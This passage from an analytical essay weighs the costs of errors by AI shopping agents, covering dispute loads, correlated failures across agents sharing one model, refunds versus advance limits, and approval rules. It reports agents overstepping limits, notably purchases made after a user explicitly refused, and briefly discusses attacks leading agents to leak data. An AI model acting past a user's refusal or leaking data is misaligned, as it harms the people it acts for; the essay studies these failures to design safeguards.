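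The harm from a disclosure can be hard to price even when everyone knows about the disclosure. The OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, investigated an earlier release of Medicare data, which did not involve AI. The health department had taken steps to hide people's identities before publishing the data. A month later, three researchers found they could reverse the encryption of the numbers that identified doctors and other providers. Anyone who had priced the harm on the day of release would have missed this risk.

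### The load from a million agents

Even errors that meet all five conditions take time to handle. Suppose one million agents each make five purchases a week and 1 percent of the purchases are wrong:

1,000,000 × 5 × 52 × 0.01 = 2,600,000 errors a year

For each user, that is 2.6 wrong purchases out of 260, which is a nuisance but probably tolerable. If every error led to a dispute, the agents would add only about 2.5 percent to the 106 million disputes that Visa processed in 2025. But their dispute rate would be about 25 times Visa's usual rate of roughly four in 10,000 transactions, and 40 million such agents would generate about as many disputes as Visa processed that year.

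The 1 percent error rate is an assumption, and the number of errors changes in proportion to it. At 0.1 percent there would be 260,000 errors, and at 10 percent, 26 million. In published tests, agents fail far more than 1 percent of the time. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), eight agents ran 100 trials each and achieved the shopper's goal in 33 to 66 percent of them. The agent with the highest score also tended to buy too much. These results can't be used as a forecast, because such tests are deliberately hard and many real purchases are repeat orders for things like detergent.

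Small errors may cost more to dispute than they are worth. If the average error costs $40, the 2.6 million errors add up to $104 million. If each dispute cost at least $80, as merchants report for first-party misuse, handling all of them would cost at least $208 million, twice the amount in dispute.

### When one fault reaches many users

An annual average is useful for planning only if the agents' errors are mostly independent. One percent of 5 million weekly purchases is 50,000 errors. If each error were independent of the others, the standard deviation of the weekly total would be

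√(5,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 222

The total would then almost always be within 700 of 50,000, so the agents' provider could hire enough staff and set aside enough money for refunds.

But many agents run on the same model, so one fault can affect all of them at once, which is called correlated failure. Suppose an update makes the agents get one purchase in ten wrong, and the provider takes two days to withdraw it. Users make about 1.43 million purchases in that time, so about 143,000 are wrong instead of the usual 14,000, which is almost three weeks' worth of errors at the usual rate. A fault that spoiled every purchase would produce a year's usual 2.6 million errors in less than four days.

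A burst of mistaken orders from AI agents can exhaust the provider's refund reserve, leaving it unable to pay. It can also create a backlog, so some buyers miss deadlines for returning goods. One shop might receive thousands of orders for the same wrong product, and the chargebacks could push it over the card network's dispute limit even though it shipped what the agents ordered.

Some evidence suggests that agents' errors cluster. Anthropic reports that in another of its tests, four separate runs of one model mistook the same real company for the test's fictional target. Using several companies' models may not fully solve the problem, since all seven models that Du and colleagues tested did worse on hidden requirements than on visible ones. The published averages don't show how often the models failed on the same tasks.

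Finding everyone affected can also be expensive. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. The company had notified over 100 organizations. They were not all affected by the same fault, and OpenAI prefers to notify an organization when in doubt, but the count suggests how many outsiders one developer's agents can reach.

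Stock markets become less willing to break trades as an event widens. Once 20 or more securities are involved, a trade's price must be at least 30 percent away from the reference price. Applying the same idea to purchases by AI agents would be hard to justify. A high threshold protects traders who relied on prices that were moving across the whole market, but unwanted boots are no more useful to a buyer when 100,000 other people received them too. The shops do have a similar interest in keeping the sales final, because they shipped the goods in good faith. Making the agent's provider pay would protect both the buyers and the shops.

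### How much do partial repair and advance limits help?

A defender of reversal can accept all of this and still argue that partial repair reduces losses, and that limits set beforehand can cover part of the rest. The package incident supports the first claim. The automatic removal came too late for 15 systems, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that it limited exposure. The simulated database tests of Recourse also support this claim, since it cut uncompensated harm by about half.

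How much reversal reduces losses depends on which errors it leaves in place. Suppose, for illustration, that agents make 990 wrong purchases that cost $40 each and leak data ten times at a cost of $20,000 each. Full refunds for all the purchases would reverse 99 percent of the errors but recover only 17 percent of the $239,600 loss. Limits that prevented eight of the ten leaks would save another $160,000, about four times as much as the refunds. Any rate of successful reversals will look too favorable if the worst errors can't be reversed.

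The simplest limit is to ask the user before every purchase. If each approval takes ten seconds, a million users making 260 million purchases a year would spend about 722,000 hours on approvals. At a 1 percent error rate, the 2.6 million disputes would take about 867,000 hours if each took 20 minutes of somebody's time. The two totals are equal at an error rate of about 0.8 percent, and below that rate disputes take less time than approvals. At 0.1 percent, disputes would take only 87,000 hours, compared with 722,000 for approvals. This comparison favors approval because it assumes that users catch every error.

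The result is different for a serious action that nobody can undo. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, ten seconds cost about eight cents, so asking first is worthwhile if it prevents a $20,000 leak even once in 240,000 requests. This supports the argument in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an organization should require more evidence and independent review for actions that are harder to repair.

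A limit also has to cover the right actions. *Can You Undo It?* applies several approval rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It links a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. A simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have required approval for that action in 18 of them. A stricter rule, which also treated web requests as possible data leaks, would have required it in all 29. The stricter rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs, but both rules produced about 1.6 requests per run. Nobody approved or refused anything in this test, so it can't show how many attacks people would have stopped.

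An agent can't be trusted to enforce its own limits either. *ShopSimulator* (2026) examines failed runs of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Nearly 80 percent of the errors at the purchase step were purchases the agent made without confirming the details or after the user had explicitly refused. A limit is more reliable if a separate system, such as a wallet or payment network, can block the purchase.

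Limits set in advance work best for amounts, recipients and access to data. If Joan's agent never has access to her customer records, it can't leak them. Limits help much less when the agent misunderstands what she wants, because a rule to block the wrong shoes would need the information about her taste that the agent lacked.

Limits on single agents also don't control a correlated failure, since a million agents with a $120 limit each could still waste $120 million. The provider needs to limit the whole group, for example by releasing an update to 1 percent of users first. The two-day fault would then cause about 1,400 wrong purchases instead of 143,000, if somebody noticed it before the wider release. Wrong shoes may take several days to arrive, so the provider would have to wait at least that long.

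Partial repair could also encourage people to delegate more. If an undo button halves the average loss per task but leads users to give their agents three times as many tasks, total losses rise by 50 percent. The interface in *Task-State Governance* is meant to discourage false confidence by showing users, before a rollback, which effects the rollback can't undo. The warning would be more useful before the agent acts, when the user can still withhold permission.
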